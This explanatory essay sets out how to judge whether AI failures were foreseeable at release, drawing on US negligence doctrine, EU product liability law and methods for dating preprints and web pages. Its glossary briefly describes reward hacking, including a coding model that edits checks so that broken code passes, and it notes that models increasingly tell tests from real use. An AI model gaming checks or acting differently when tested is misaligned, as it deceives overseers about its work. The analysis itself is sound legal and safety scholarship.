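# Establishing What AI Failure Modes Were Foreseeable When a Model Was Released

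## What it means to ask whether an AI failure was foreseeable

In November 2026 the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, alleged that a cyberattack by the company's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) had been "entirely foreseeable". People often make this claim after an AI system fails in public, and developers often answer that nobody could have known. To check either claim, an investigator has to work out what people knew about such failures when the developer acted, and what they could have found out by then, leaving aside anything learned later. Much of this is ordinary historical work with dated papers, company documents and records of attacks. But two people can agree on every dated fact and still disagree about whether a failure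 was foreseeable, because they mean different things by the word or describe the failure at different levels of detail.

### Failure modes and cut-off dates

A failure mode is a recurring way in which an AI system goes wrong. Inventing court decisions is a failure mode of chatbots, and the brief full of invented decisions that lawyers filed in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* was a single incident of it. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, collects incidents. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database's editors count alleged harms and near misses as incidents, and file harms that have yet to occur or come to light separately as "issues". Product safety specialists would call these issues hazards. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) explains the term with household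 bleach: the bleach is a hazard, a chemical burn is the harm, and the risk combines the chance of a burn with its severity. A failure mode is a hazard in this sense. People can describe it for years before it hurts anyone, so a lack of recorded incidents does not show that a failure was unforeseeable.

The cut-off date is the day of the decision being judged, whether the developer was releasing a model, updating it or starting a test. Anything first published after that day is excluded.

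A model that runs on its developer's own servers usually has more than one release date. The developer can replace it overnight without its users doing anything, and each replacement is a new decision, made with more knowledge than the last. A flaw that nobody had described at launch may be the subject of several papers by the fourth update. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products allows for this. According to the summary in the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*, a company may escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to find the defect, and the relevant period includes the time when the product was still within the manufacturer's control. So the question of whether a company knew about a flaw when it released its chatbot has a definite answer only for a specific version.

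### Known, knowable and unknowable

A failure mode was known if someone had found and recorded it by the cut-off date. It was knowable if nobody had done so but the methods available at the time would have revealed it, and unknowable if those methods would not have revealed it. Courts have had to make these distinctions for older technologies, and *Foreseeability Decoded* (de Villiers, 2015) reviews cases in which the science was still developing.

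A fact can be known somewhere and still be out of reach for the person who needed it. Accessible knowledge is the narrower category of knowledge that had circulated enough by the cut-off date for a developer to be expected to find it. In *Tremain v. Pike*, decided in England in 1969, a farm worker had caught Weil's disease, which rats pass on in their urine. Doctors and agriculture officials knew of the disease, but on the evidence before the judge, farmers did not, and the judge held that the employer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Decades later, a building worker with the same illness won his case because the danger was by then well known in his line of work. AI companies can seldom use the farmer's defence, because they employ specialists and, as *Operational Agency* (2026) points out, the law holds people with superior knowledge to a proportionately higher standard of care.

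De Villiers's main example of an unknowable risk is HIV. Researchers isolated the virus only in 1983 and confirmed its link to AIDS a year later. Doctors who had negligently ordered blood transfusions early in the epidemic were not held liable when their patients developed AIDS, even though doctors already knew that blood could carry other infections.

The line between knowable and unknowable failures is less clear than it looks in these cases. In *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing*, a worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten sodium cyanide. A chemical reaction that no scientist had described then produced steam, and the eruption burned people nearby. The company won the case. Someone could presumably have discovered the reaction beforehand by heating a piece of the material, but nobody had a reason to. Similarly, a tester can in principle discover almost any behaviour of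 a chatbot by typing the right words. A failure must therefore count as knowable only if a method for finding it existed and something already on record gave a developer reason to use that method. If it were enough that some experiment would have revealed the failure, nearly every failure would count as knowable.

### Foreseeable, preventable and blameworthy

De Villiers defines a result as foreseeable if, judged beforehand, the action created or increased the risk of it. A failure is preventable if some available step would have stopped it, and blameworthy if the developer ought to have taken that step. A failure can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others, though people often treat them as the same.

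A speeding driver reaches a bend just as a tree falls on the car. The car would have been somewhere else at a lawful speed, so the accident was preventable. But it was not foreseeable in de Villiers's sense, because speeding does not change the odds of a tree falling.

Chatbot developers know that some answers will be false, but Yao (2026) observes in *Acting with AI* that they cannot predict which false statement a new question will produce. If no available technique eliminates the problem, the failure is foreseeable but cannot be fully prevented except by keeping the product off the market.

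Whether a developer is to blame depends partly on what prevention would have cost. The maker of a translation app could hire a linguist to check every sentence before users see it. That would prevent most harmful errors but make the app unviable as a product, and few people would call the maker negligent for not doing it. De Villiers notes that negligence law weighs the cost of a missing precaution against how much it would have reduced all the foreseeable risks, not just the risk that led to the harm. A safety test that looks too expensive for one failure mode may therefore be worth its cost if it covers five. A court can also hold someone liable for a danger they never thought about if they should have looked into it.

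Old documents can largely settle what was foreseeable. They are less useful for deciding whether a failure could have been prevented, because that depends on what a fix would have done. Assigning blame also requires a judgement about burdens and duties, which the documents can't provide.

### Three levels of description

Suppose a parent leaves a full, hot kettle on the kitchen counter with its cord hanging over the edge, and the water scalds a toddler. Whether the parent could have foreseen this depends on which of three levels we describe it at. The parent could plainly have foreseen the kind of harm, a small child burned in a kitchen. With a moment's thought, the parent could also have foreseen the mechanism, a child pulling on the hanging cord and bringing the hot water down. But the parent could not have foreseen the exact incident, in which a two-year-old cousin, visiting on a Sunday,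 grabbed the cord while chasing the cat. If the burn had instead come from a hidden crack in the kettle that opened as the water boiled, the kind of harm would have been just as foreseeable, but the mechanism would not.

Lawyers have argued for about a century over how specifically to describe an accident when asking whether it was foreseeable. *Foreseeability Conventions*, a law review article, recounts the torts scholar Clarence Morris's complaint that, outside the obvious cases, an accident is unforeseeable if described in detail and foreseeable if described in general terms, and that there was "no authoritative guide to the proper way to describe facts". The best-known example is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, from 1928. Railway guards helped a man with a parcel onto a moving train, the parcel fell, fireworks inside it exploded, and some scales at the far end of the platform toppled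 onto a woman. Nobody could have foreseen that sequence, though anyone could have foreseen that careless railway staff might injure people on a platform. The majority and the dissent divided along these lines.

Courts settle on how generally to describe events in each field of law. When dust exploded in a chewing gum factory and killed six employees, a New York court threw out the criminal case because the particular explosion had not been foreseeable, although the owners knew that the dust might explode. According to *Foreseeability Conventions*, the same facts would have led to substantial liability in a civil suit, where judges describe events more generally.

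Whether a harm was foreseeable often depends on how it happened. The burned bystanders in the *Doughty* case lost because the chemical reaction was different from an ordinary splash, which was an obvious danger of hot liquid. An English employee who got frostbite on a long winter drive for work won, although frostbite is rare in England, because the court saw it as a variant of the injuries that severe cold normally causes. How closely a variant must resemble the expected harm is a matter of judgement, and it will be for AI too.

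If the cut-off date for the invented court decisions is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the kind of harm was already on record. Laura Weidinger and colleagues had listed material harm from false information, with medicine and law as examples, in a catalogue of language-model risks that Derczynski and colleagues reproduce. No one could have predicted those particular fictitious cases in that brief. The remaining question is whether people had noticed before the release that language models make up plausible references, and answering it requires a search.

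Some writers would count a failure as foreseeable if its general type was. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) cites a case in which a burning rat set off a gasoline explosion. The court imposed liability because explosions are an expected danger of gasoline, whatever ignites it. By the same reasoning, if a type of model is known to behave erratically, the particular disaster need not have been predictable. Yao reports a similar view among legal scholars, that alignment failures (cases of a system acting against its makers' or users' intentions) are foreseeable as a class. Yao accepts this as a ground for some duty of care, but objects that it does not help divide the fault between a developer and a user. If it is enough to know that models sometimes misbehave, then every failure of every language model was also foreseeable from the start, and foreseeability no longer distinguishes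 a careless release from a careful one. It is more useful to ask whether the mechanism behind a failure was known, because a developer can test for a known mechanism.

### How developers train and test language models

Most of these mechanisms come from how developers build the systems. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Preference training then steers it towards answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A coding model, for example, might be scored on whether its code passes automatic checks. Preference training often uses reinforcement learning too, with the ratings as the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes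 a growing share of recent progress to techniques applied after pretraining. This matters for foreseeability because one pretrained model can lead to several releases that fail in different ways.

Before release, developers test models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and with red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Neither method is guaranteed to find every failure. Most benchmarks cover one specific failure mode, and Derczynski and colleagues warn that they become less useful as models and language change and as developers get used to them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, testing has also become harder because models now more often distinguish tests from real use.

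Four terms recur in what follows.

- Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or of the user's own interest. Preference training can encourage it, since people like to hear that they are right.
- Prompt injection is text in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which the model wrongly treats as instructions.
- Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. A coding model that edits the checks so that its broken program passes is an example.
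- A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks that work for the same underlying reason form a jailbreak class, and a new wording within an old class is a variant in roughly the sense of the frostbite case.

### A procedure in seven steps

The steps below combine habits from three fields. Lawyers pay attention to levels of description and to the cost of precautions, historians avoid reading later knowledge back into the past, and systematic reviewers, who gather all the research on a question by a stated method, keep a written record of their search. This combination is not an agreed standard, and another investigator could reasonably order or weight the steps differently.

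1. State the failure at all three levels before searching. An investigator who searches first will be tempted to choose the description that fits whatever turned up.

2. Fix the cut-off date and name the version of the model. Where several decisions are in dispute, such as a launch and two later updates, each needs its own run through the remaining steps.

3. Search only sources that were public by that date, and keep a log. The log lists the places, the search terms and the searches that found nothing, so that someone else can repeat the work. Searching for the behaviour as well as its name helps, because a failure often gets its name some time after the first description. What the company knew privately belongs in a separate file: it may matter a great deal for blame, but it does not show what the field knew.

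4. Grade how widely each finding was known and accepted. The British agriculture ministry had mentioned Weil's disease in a bulletin on rats and mice in 1961 and reprinted it in 1967, de Villiers notes, but never sent it to farmers. A single forum post can be a document of that kind. A rough scale is enough, running from a single obscure mention to general acceptance among specialists.

5. Count the warnings that came to nothing. If researchers had warned of forty failures by the cut-off date and two of them happened, a developer facing all forty had much less to go on than a reader who now sees only the two. This is a guard against hindsight bias, the tendency to find an outcome more predictable once one knows it. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) makes the related point that failures nobody has yet observed are hard to foresee even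 when they look predictable afterwards. Some warnings fail to come true because developers acted on them, and those need a separate count.

6. Ask whether a test existed and what it would have cost. In a negligence case the injured party has to show that the missing precaution was technically feasible and worth its price, and the same two questions apply here. The price includes delay and false alarms as well as staff and computing. Cheap aids can change the answer. *RiskLens* (2026) describes Farsight, a tool that shows developers reports of past incidents resembling the application they are building, and BLIP, which collects accounts of technology's unwanted effects from online articles. Such a tool counts only if it was available by the cut-off date.

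7. Give a separate verdict for each level. A typical result might be that the kind of harm was known, the mechanism knowable and the exact incident unknowable. The exact incident will nearly always come out as unknowable, so a developer who proves only that has proved very little, and so has a critic who proves only that someone once predicted the general kind of harm.

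## Legal tests of what a developer should have known

In the United States, someone injured by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence, but must show that the developer took too little care against a danger it should have foreseen. In the European Union, the same person can rely on product liability instead, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. The developer may still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. A developer can therefore be liable under one set of rules but not the other, on the same dated record.

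### Duty, breach and proximate cause

A US negligence claim has five elements: the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the person suffered an injury, the breach in fact caused the injury, and the two were connected closely enough for liability to be fair. Lawyers call this last element proximate cause. Courts consider foreseeability when they assess duty, breach and proximate cause (Abungu 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*).

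Duty is a question of law, so a judge decides it and can end the case before a jury hears it. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding duty, but courts in most states do, and they disagree about what must be foreseeable. The legal scholar Jonathan Cardi reviewed the case law of every US jurisdiction and found courts split almost equally among four approaches: considering whether the harm was foreseeable, whether harm to the particular plaintiff was, whether the risk was, or foreseeability in general.

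A jury usually decides whether the defendant breached a duty of care. Jurors ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done, given what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The exact injury does not have to be foreseeable. Cardi imagines two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox, and the other kills two teenagers. They owe very different damages but are equally negligent, because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

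Jurors also usually decide proximate cause, by asking whether the injury was of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable. A claim can still fail on proximate cause if the type of injury, the chain of events or the victim was too far from what the defendant could have expected.

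Whether an accident was foreseeable depends on how it is described, so each side picks the description that helps its case. In *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels*, a young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline near a lit gas heater when a rat caught fire at the heater and ignited the fumes. His employer would win if the question were whether it should have expected a burning rat, but his family would win if the question were whether it should have expected gasoline fumes to explode near an open flame. The Mississippi Supreme Court decided for the family in 1949.

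The same choice arises in one of Abungu's hypothetical cases. An AI agent that controls a home's appliances turns on the stove while the resident is asleep, and something beside it catches fire. The resident will say that an agent that controlled a stove used it dangerously. The developer will describe the particular sequence of instructions, sensor readings and planning steps that led to the fire, and say that no one had seen anything like it.

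The broad description makes it harder for the resident to prove a breach, though. The resident has to say what the developer should have done differently, which usually means identifying a mechanism the developer could have tested for. So plaintiffs have good reason to describe the risk broadly to the judge, who decides on duty, and then the mechanism, if they can find it, to the jury.

### The Hand formula

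Judge Learned Hand put the weighing of risks against precautions into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose a developer could run extra tests for one failure mode before releasing an update, at a cost of $200,000 in staff, computing and delay. The failure would do about $5 million of harm, and a reasonable developer would put the chance of it at 2%. The expected loss is $100,000, which is less than the tests cost, so the developer may skip them. But if a research group publishes an experiment a month before the release in which similar models fail this way, and the reasonable estimate rises to 10%, the expected loss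 becomes $500,000. Skipping the tests is then negligent, even if they would catch only half of the failures, because they would still prevent $250,000 of expected harm.

The two versions of the example have the same model and tests and differ only in the published record, which is why the cut-off date matters so much in a negligence case. P is the probability as it looked on that date, although hindsight bias makes it hard for jurors to believe afterwards that the chance was ever 2%.

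The formula helps little with a failure that nobody has described, because there is no basis for estimating P. Some scholars also reject its use in cases of bodily injury. Gregory Keating, whom Abungu cites, argues that tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence) should require people to avert physical harm as far as they reasonably can, even where a cost-benefit analysis would excuse them from doing so.

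### Abungu's argument for an easier duty test

Developers of AI agents can argue in such cases that these systems are so complex and independent that no one could have predicted what they would do. Cecil Abungu, a legal researcher at Cambridge, thinks judges should not let this defence end a case at the duty stage. Abungu's argument covers only personal injuries caused by agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human supervision.

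Engineers define a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and they leave everything else out. A coffee machine, for example, takes in water and beans and produces coffee, and its designers don't consider where the water comes from. Abungu, who borrows the example from Andrew Selbst and two co-authors, calls decisions about what to leave out "abstraction choices".

The next premise is that AI systems are opaque and unpredictable because of choices developers make. Developers could have used decision trees or small neural networks, whose workings people can follow, but they chose transformers, the far more complex design behind today's language models, because transformers perform better. They also choose to make systems independent when they use reinforcement learning, which lets the model find its own strategy and leaves developers unable to say how it will handle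 every situation.

Abungu then argues that defendants should not benefit from an obstacle they created, a principle US courts already accept in some cases. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. A lifeguard would have been a witness, so the California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its failure to provide one had not caused the deaths. By analogy, a company should not win a case because the system it built was unpredictable. Abungu adds that tort law has long protected people's bodies more strongly than their money, and that corporations respond to court decisions, so liability should make them more careful.

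The last premise is that the obstacle lies in the judge's decision on duty. Abungu describes a hospital's scheduling agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In a state such as New York, where judges look closely at the particular facts when they decide on duty, the developer could argue that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and might win before trial. Abungu thinks juries already give both sides a fair chance on breach and proximate cause.

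Abungu would change only the duty stage, where judges would treat any personal injury from an AI agent's misuse, misalignment (acting against human intentions) or malfunction as foreseeable and leave the detailed facts to the jury. The proposal would change nothing in Oregon, where courts in effect presume foreseeability. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty but let policy reasons defeat it. Abungu would allow this only in extraordinary situations, such as a serious threat to national security.

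The premise about choice is the easiest to attack. A decision tree can't hold a conversation or run a hospital's operating schedule from written instructions, so for many products the real alternative to an opaque model was no product. Abungu concedes that the transparent designs are less accurate and harder to scale. Still, a company that knowingly sells a system it cannot fully predict has accepted some risk that the system will misbehave. This seems enough to justify a duty of care, but a jury would still need another basis for deciding what the company should have done.

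### What the other scholars add

Some years earlier, Selbst (2020) had raised a deeper difficulty in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, which considers people who rely on AI recommendations, such as doctors. These tools are useful because they find patterns that humans cannot see, but for the same reason a doctor often cannot tell a brilliant recommendation from a mistaken one. Errors become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology" rather than anyone's fault. Selbst points out that no theory of negligence makes people liable for harm that greater care could not have prevented. Patients may therefore go uncompensated unless legislators step in, for example by requiring systems that people can interpret.

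Developers are better placed than doctors to foresee errors because they can run a model on thousands of past cases and measure how often it goes wrong. An error that surprises the doctor may be one whose rate the developer already knows. The developer can then improve the tool, restrict its use or hold it back. But if no one has thought to measure a kind of failure, Selbst's objection applies to developers too. Under Abungu's rule, the heart patient's family would reach the jury, where the developer could repeat its account of an unusual interaction to contest breach and proximate cause. Abungu accepts this and wants defendants to keep that opportunity. The rule would get more people into court, but it doesn't settle what they have to prove.

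Two scholars whose work Abungu discusses would go further, in the later stages or across negligence as a whole. Gabriel Weil would have judges find proximate cause if the developer could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unexpected. Maarten Herbosch thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, and concludes that negligence law needs adjusting rather than replacing. Neither test can be applied until someone decides how broad a "general risk" or "category" is. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues say only that it is unclear how courts will decide which injuries from AI were unforeseeable, which is the safest position for now. US courts have only recently begun to hear the first large group of tort suits about general-purpose models, including those over OpenAI's GPT-4o.

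Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also defends negligence, partly because it takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. To make proof easier, he proposes that a plaintiff could go to the jury without further evidence of a breach if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people can legitimately expect. The plaintiff would not first have to identify the faulty mechanism.

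Ramakrishnan also points out that liability can discourage developers from investigating new risks or publishing what they find, because any finding can later be used to show that they knew. Courts can reduce this incentive by holding companies to what they should have known, but they can't remove it, because the developer is often the only one able to run experiments on the newest models. If the developer doesn't run them, the risks go undiscovered and less is known on the cut-off date. Ramakrishnan concludes that lawsuits after the fact are not enough, and that government bodies or independent experts should check whether developers are investigating properly.

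### The most advanced knowledge, if it was accessible

European product liability law puts less weight on what a reasonable company would have done. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, the injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not fault. Under the development risks defence, the producer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the producer put the product into circulation.

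The United Kingdom, then a member state, wrote a softer-sounding version of the defence into its Consumer Protection Act 1987. The test was whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission sued, arguing that this wording turned strict liability into liability for negligence. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997, Case C-300/95), the European Court of Justice dismissed the action because no British judge had yet read the Act in the way the Commission feared. The judgment also set out what the defence means.

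The relevant knowledge includes the most advanced knowledge in any industrial sector, and the usual practice of the producer's own industry does not set the standard. What the particular producer knew does not matter either, because the law presumes that producers are informed. The court limited the relevant knowledge to what was accessible when the product went into circulation, but it did not define "accessible" and left the difficulties to national courts.

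The best guidance on that word comes from the court's Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the judges before they ruled. His test was whether the information had a real opportunity to circulate. In his example, a European producer should know of a study by an American university published in an international English-language journal, but can't be expected to know of similar research by an academic in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal that did not circulate outside the region.

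That example is out of date. *The development risks defence*, an undated Hogan Lovells article from before mid-2019, points out that anyone can now find a Chinese paper and a rough translation of it in seconds, and concludes that companies can no longer realistically plead a lack of access. It argues that the problem now is that there is too much to read and a lot of it is wrong. A search for measles and encephalitis would have returned a few hundred papers in 2000 and many tens of thousands when the article was written. The article also cites a survey in which 70% of researchers had tried and failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. A small manufacturer might get some sympathy for this problem, but the developer of a language model that can search and summarise papers will get less.

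Another uncertainty is what has to be discoverable. legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* reproduces part of *A v National Blood Authority*, an English case from 2001 in which 114 people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions and blood products. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period the blood service had no test that could find it in a given bag. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence protects producers only against unknown risks, and that once a risk is known it makes no difference that the producer can't detect it in the individual item. If courts follow the same reasoning, a developer won't be able to rely on the defence by arguing that nobody could have predicted a particular false answer from a chatbot, if people already knew that such models produce false answers. The court would still have to find that this makes the product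 defective.

### Howells's five stages

Between a discovery that no one has made and one that everyone accepts there is a lot of room. Howells (1999), in *The Millennium Bug and Product Liability*, divides it into five stages:

1. Pre-discovery: the risk is unknowable, or at least nobody has put the available facts together.
2. Discovery: someone has found the risk.
3. Dissemination as a minority opinion: the finding has circulated, but most experts don't accept it.
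4. Majority acceptance: most experts accept it, and a minority disagree for valid reasons.
5. Recognition: the finding is part of accepted knowledge, and those who still reject it are on the fringes.

Howells places the start of strict liability under the 1985 directive at stage 3 and the start of negligence liability at stage 5. Strict liability starts earlier because a producer must take account of a correct finding once it is accessible, even if most experts think it is nonsense at the time. In a negligence case, the producer can argue that the rest of the industry saw no problem either.

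The move from stage 2 to stage 3 depends on how far a discovery has spread. Howells thinks telling colleagues would probably not be enough, and a conference talk might not be either, especially if the proceedings stay private. Publication is more likely to count, depending on its language and how widely it circulates. He admits that this test is close to the one for negligence.

Howells applied the scale to the millennium bug a few months before 2000. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save expensive memory, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. The directive barred claims more than ten years after a product was supplied, so for injuries caused by system failures on 1 January 2000, only products supplied from 1990 onwards mattered. By then the technical literature had discussed the bug fairly widely, and some earlier computers had already had a similar problem at the change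 of a decade. The finding had therefore reached at least stage 3, and Howells thought the development risks defence would not be available. In negligence, some producers could still have argued that their own sector had not yet recognised the danger.

The producers could also argue that using four-digit years would have made their products much more expensive, or that they had expected customers to replace the machines well before 2000. Howells thought these arguments belonged to the question of whether the product was defective, which depends on how much safety people are entitled to expect. He would have abolished the development risks defence for this reason.

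His scale is useful for AI because it distinguishes how widely a view has circulated from how widely it is accepted, and many AI failure modes were once a published minority view. But in the United States, negligence liability probably begins before stage 5. Howells relied on English cases that gave a lot of weight to common professional practice, while Abungu cites US courts that found a whole industry's custom inadequate. Howells suspected that demanding judges would make the difference "more theoretical than real".

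A problem with Stage 3 is that many minority opinions circulate at any time, and a company learns only later which were right. Strict liability ignores the ones that were wrong. This may be fair for deciding who pays for an injury, since otherwise the victim does. But strict liability does little to show whether the company deserves blame, and an investigator who wants to know that still has to count the false alarms.

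### The 2024 directive

The European Union's Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). Earlier products stay under the old rules. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The European Union published a correction on 7 May 2026, so anyone relying on the directive's exact wording should use the consolidated version.

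Under the new directive, software counts as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or the company's servers, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information does not count as a product, so there may be disputes over chatbots that output only text. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Purely financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough to bring a claim.

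The 1985 version of the development risks defence considered only the moment when the product went into circulation. The defence remains, but the manufacturer now has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, which for a chatbot on the developer's servers is the whole life of the service.

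The word "or" makes the defence ambiguous. A company could argue that it only has to prove that the defect couldn't have been discovered at launch. But one paragraph of the preamble mentions only the period of control when it describes the defence, which suggests that later discoveries count as well. On that reading, a developer who keeps a model running after researchers publish a serious flaw in it loses the defence. Courts will have to decide which reading is correct. A company can't avoid liability by proving that the defect arose after launch if the defect came from software under the company's control or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

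If an update or an AI system's own continued learning substantially modifies a product, the directive treats the modified product as reaching the market on the day of the change. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that similarly refers to a system's release or last update. Under the directive, an earlier version is not defective merely because a better one exists.

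Foreseeability is also part of the definition of a defect. A court has to consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, including some kinds of misuse. The directive's preamble gives the examples of a machine operator losing concentration and the behaviour of children. The EU's AI Act has a related term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the dangers of such misuse once the Act's duties for them apply. So a company that sells a homework helper should expect pupils to ask it about their health or love lives, even if its terms of use forbid it. A deliberate criminal attack fits the idea of foreseeable use less easily, since the preamble refers to lawful behaviour.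 But if a security weakness makes the product defective, the company's liability is not reduced because an outsider exploited it.

Warnings do not protect the manufacturer of a defective product from liability either, as the preamble rules out avoiding it "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". The preamble also addresses Abungu's question, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. This is in tension with the development risks defence. Courts could reconcile the two with reasoning like that in the hepatitis case, by holding that the company knew its product might behave unexpectedly even if it did not know how.

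Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can also ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant documents. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. An internal test that found the flaw before release is very good evidence that the methods of the time could find it, even though what the company knew is formally irrelevant to the defence.

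### Liability for what nobody could have known

Member states may withdraw the development risks defence, in which case a developer can be held liable even if the defect was undiscoverable. They can keep existing national rules that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for all products under the 1985 directive. New exclusions must be limited to specific types of product, serve a public interest such as health or security, and go no further than necessary. The state must also wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion.

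The best-known court decision to accept that result is *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982). Workers with asbestos diseases and the families of workers who had died sued the manufacturers for failing to warn them. The companies argued that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the products. The Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to hear this defence. It reasoned that manufacturers could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that liability would encourage them to invest in safety research.

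The court also doubted that a trial could establish what had been knowable, and thought it better to avoid the question. Jurors would have to work out what an experiment would have shown if someone had run it, and experts would argue about the answer at great expense.

Few courts have followed *Beshada*. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, a 1984 case about an antibiotic that discoloured children's teeth, the same court limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances and let manufacturers argue that a danger had been unknowable. But it required manufacturers to prove this, reasoning that they were best placed to know what information had been available and when.

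## Published papers and forum posts as evidence of what was known

The New Jersey court in *Beshada* doubted that a trial could establish what had been knowable when a company sold its product. For AI failures, there is at least plenty of evidence, because researchers often put their findings online before peer review and users describe odd behaviour on forums. Most of this material carries a date, but the date is easy to misread, and even a document that was certainly online by the cut-off date may have been too obscure or too doubtful for a developer to act on.

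### How to date a finding

Many AI papers first appear on arXiv, a free server for preprints, which are papers released before peer review. According to *Submission Version Availability*, a help page for authors, the server stamps each submission with the time the author clicked the submit button. Other people can read the paper only later, after moderators have checked it and the server has announced it. The paper's permanent identifier begins with the year and month of the announcement, and according to *Availability of submissions* nobody can back-date it. A paper submitted on 30 June can therefore have a July identifier. If the cut-off date falls between submission and announcement, the paper came too late.

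Revisions cause bigger errors because arXiv shows the newest version of a paper by default, under the original identifier, even though the title, author list and content may all have changed. The server keeps the old versions. Authors can replace a paper many times, although arXiv asks them to do so no more than once a week, according to *To replace an article*.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on "hallucination", the field's word for fluent text that is nonsensical or has no basis in its source. The February 2022 version has two parts, a general overview and a review of tasks such as summarising and translating. A later version adds a third part on large language models but keeps the February 2022 identifier, so a reader could mistake the third part for evidence of what researchers knew in early 2022. Quoting only from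 the last version before the cut-off date avoids this mistake.

Automated searches can make a finding look newer than it is. In *created timestamp in OAI-PMH*, Isabel Beckenbach (2025) asked why arXiv's bulk data gave a "created" date of June 2025 for a paper first submitted in 2021. arXiv staff replied that the date was for the latest version. A program that relied on this field would date the paper four years too late.

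Conference dates can also make findings look more recent than they are. Laura Weidinger and colleagues posted their catalogue of language-model risks on 8 December 2021 and published a conference version, under a different title, in 2022. Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) cites both, but a reader who saw only the conference version would date the catalogue to 2022.

The Wayback Machine, a public archive that stores timestamped copies of web pages, is often the best evidence of when an ordinary web page was published. US patent examiners presume that a page was public at the time of capture unless the applicant shows otherwise, according to *"Printed Publications" as Prior Art*, part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual. The page may have been online for years before the first capture, so the capture gives only the latest possible date of publication.

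In *Burden of proof*, the European Patent Office (EPO) accepts the automatic timestamps on blogs, discussion groups and wikis as reliable, partly because many internet services stop working if their clocks are wrong. But some sites let authors edit a post without changing its date, so a correct timestamp doesn't guarantee that the text is unchanged. Even an unedited page can contain material from different years. An entry dated 15 November 2023 on the programmer Simon Willison's blog now appears with a list of articles from November 2026 (Willison, 2023). A wiki is easier to use because its history shows who changed what and when.

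An investigator also has to check that cited documents exist, because a footnote to a 2021 warning doesn't prove that anyone gave the warning in 2021. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all the papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one reference to a work that does not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the share of such papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in a year.

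### How historians dated the dangers of asbestos

Historians and expert witnesses have spent decades working out what asbestos manufacturers could have known. Barry Castleman, whose *Asbestos: Medical and Legal Aspects* was first published in 1984, compiled a chronology from old medical journals, government reports and company papers.

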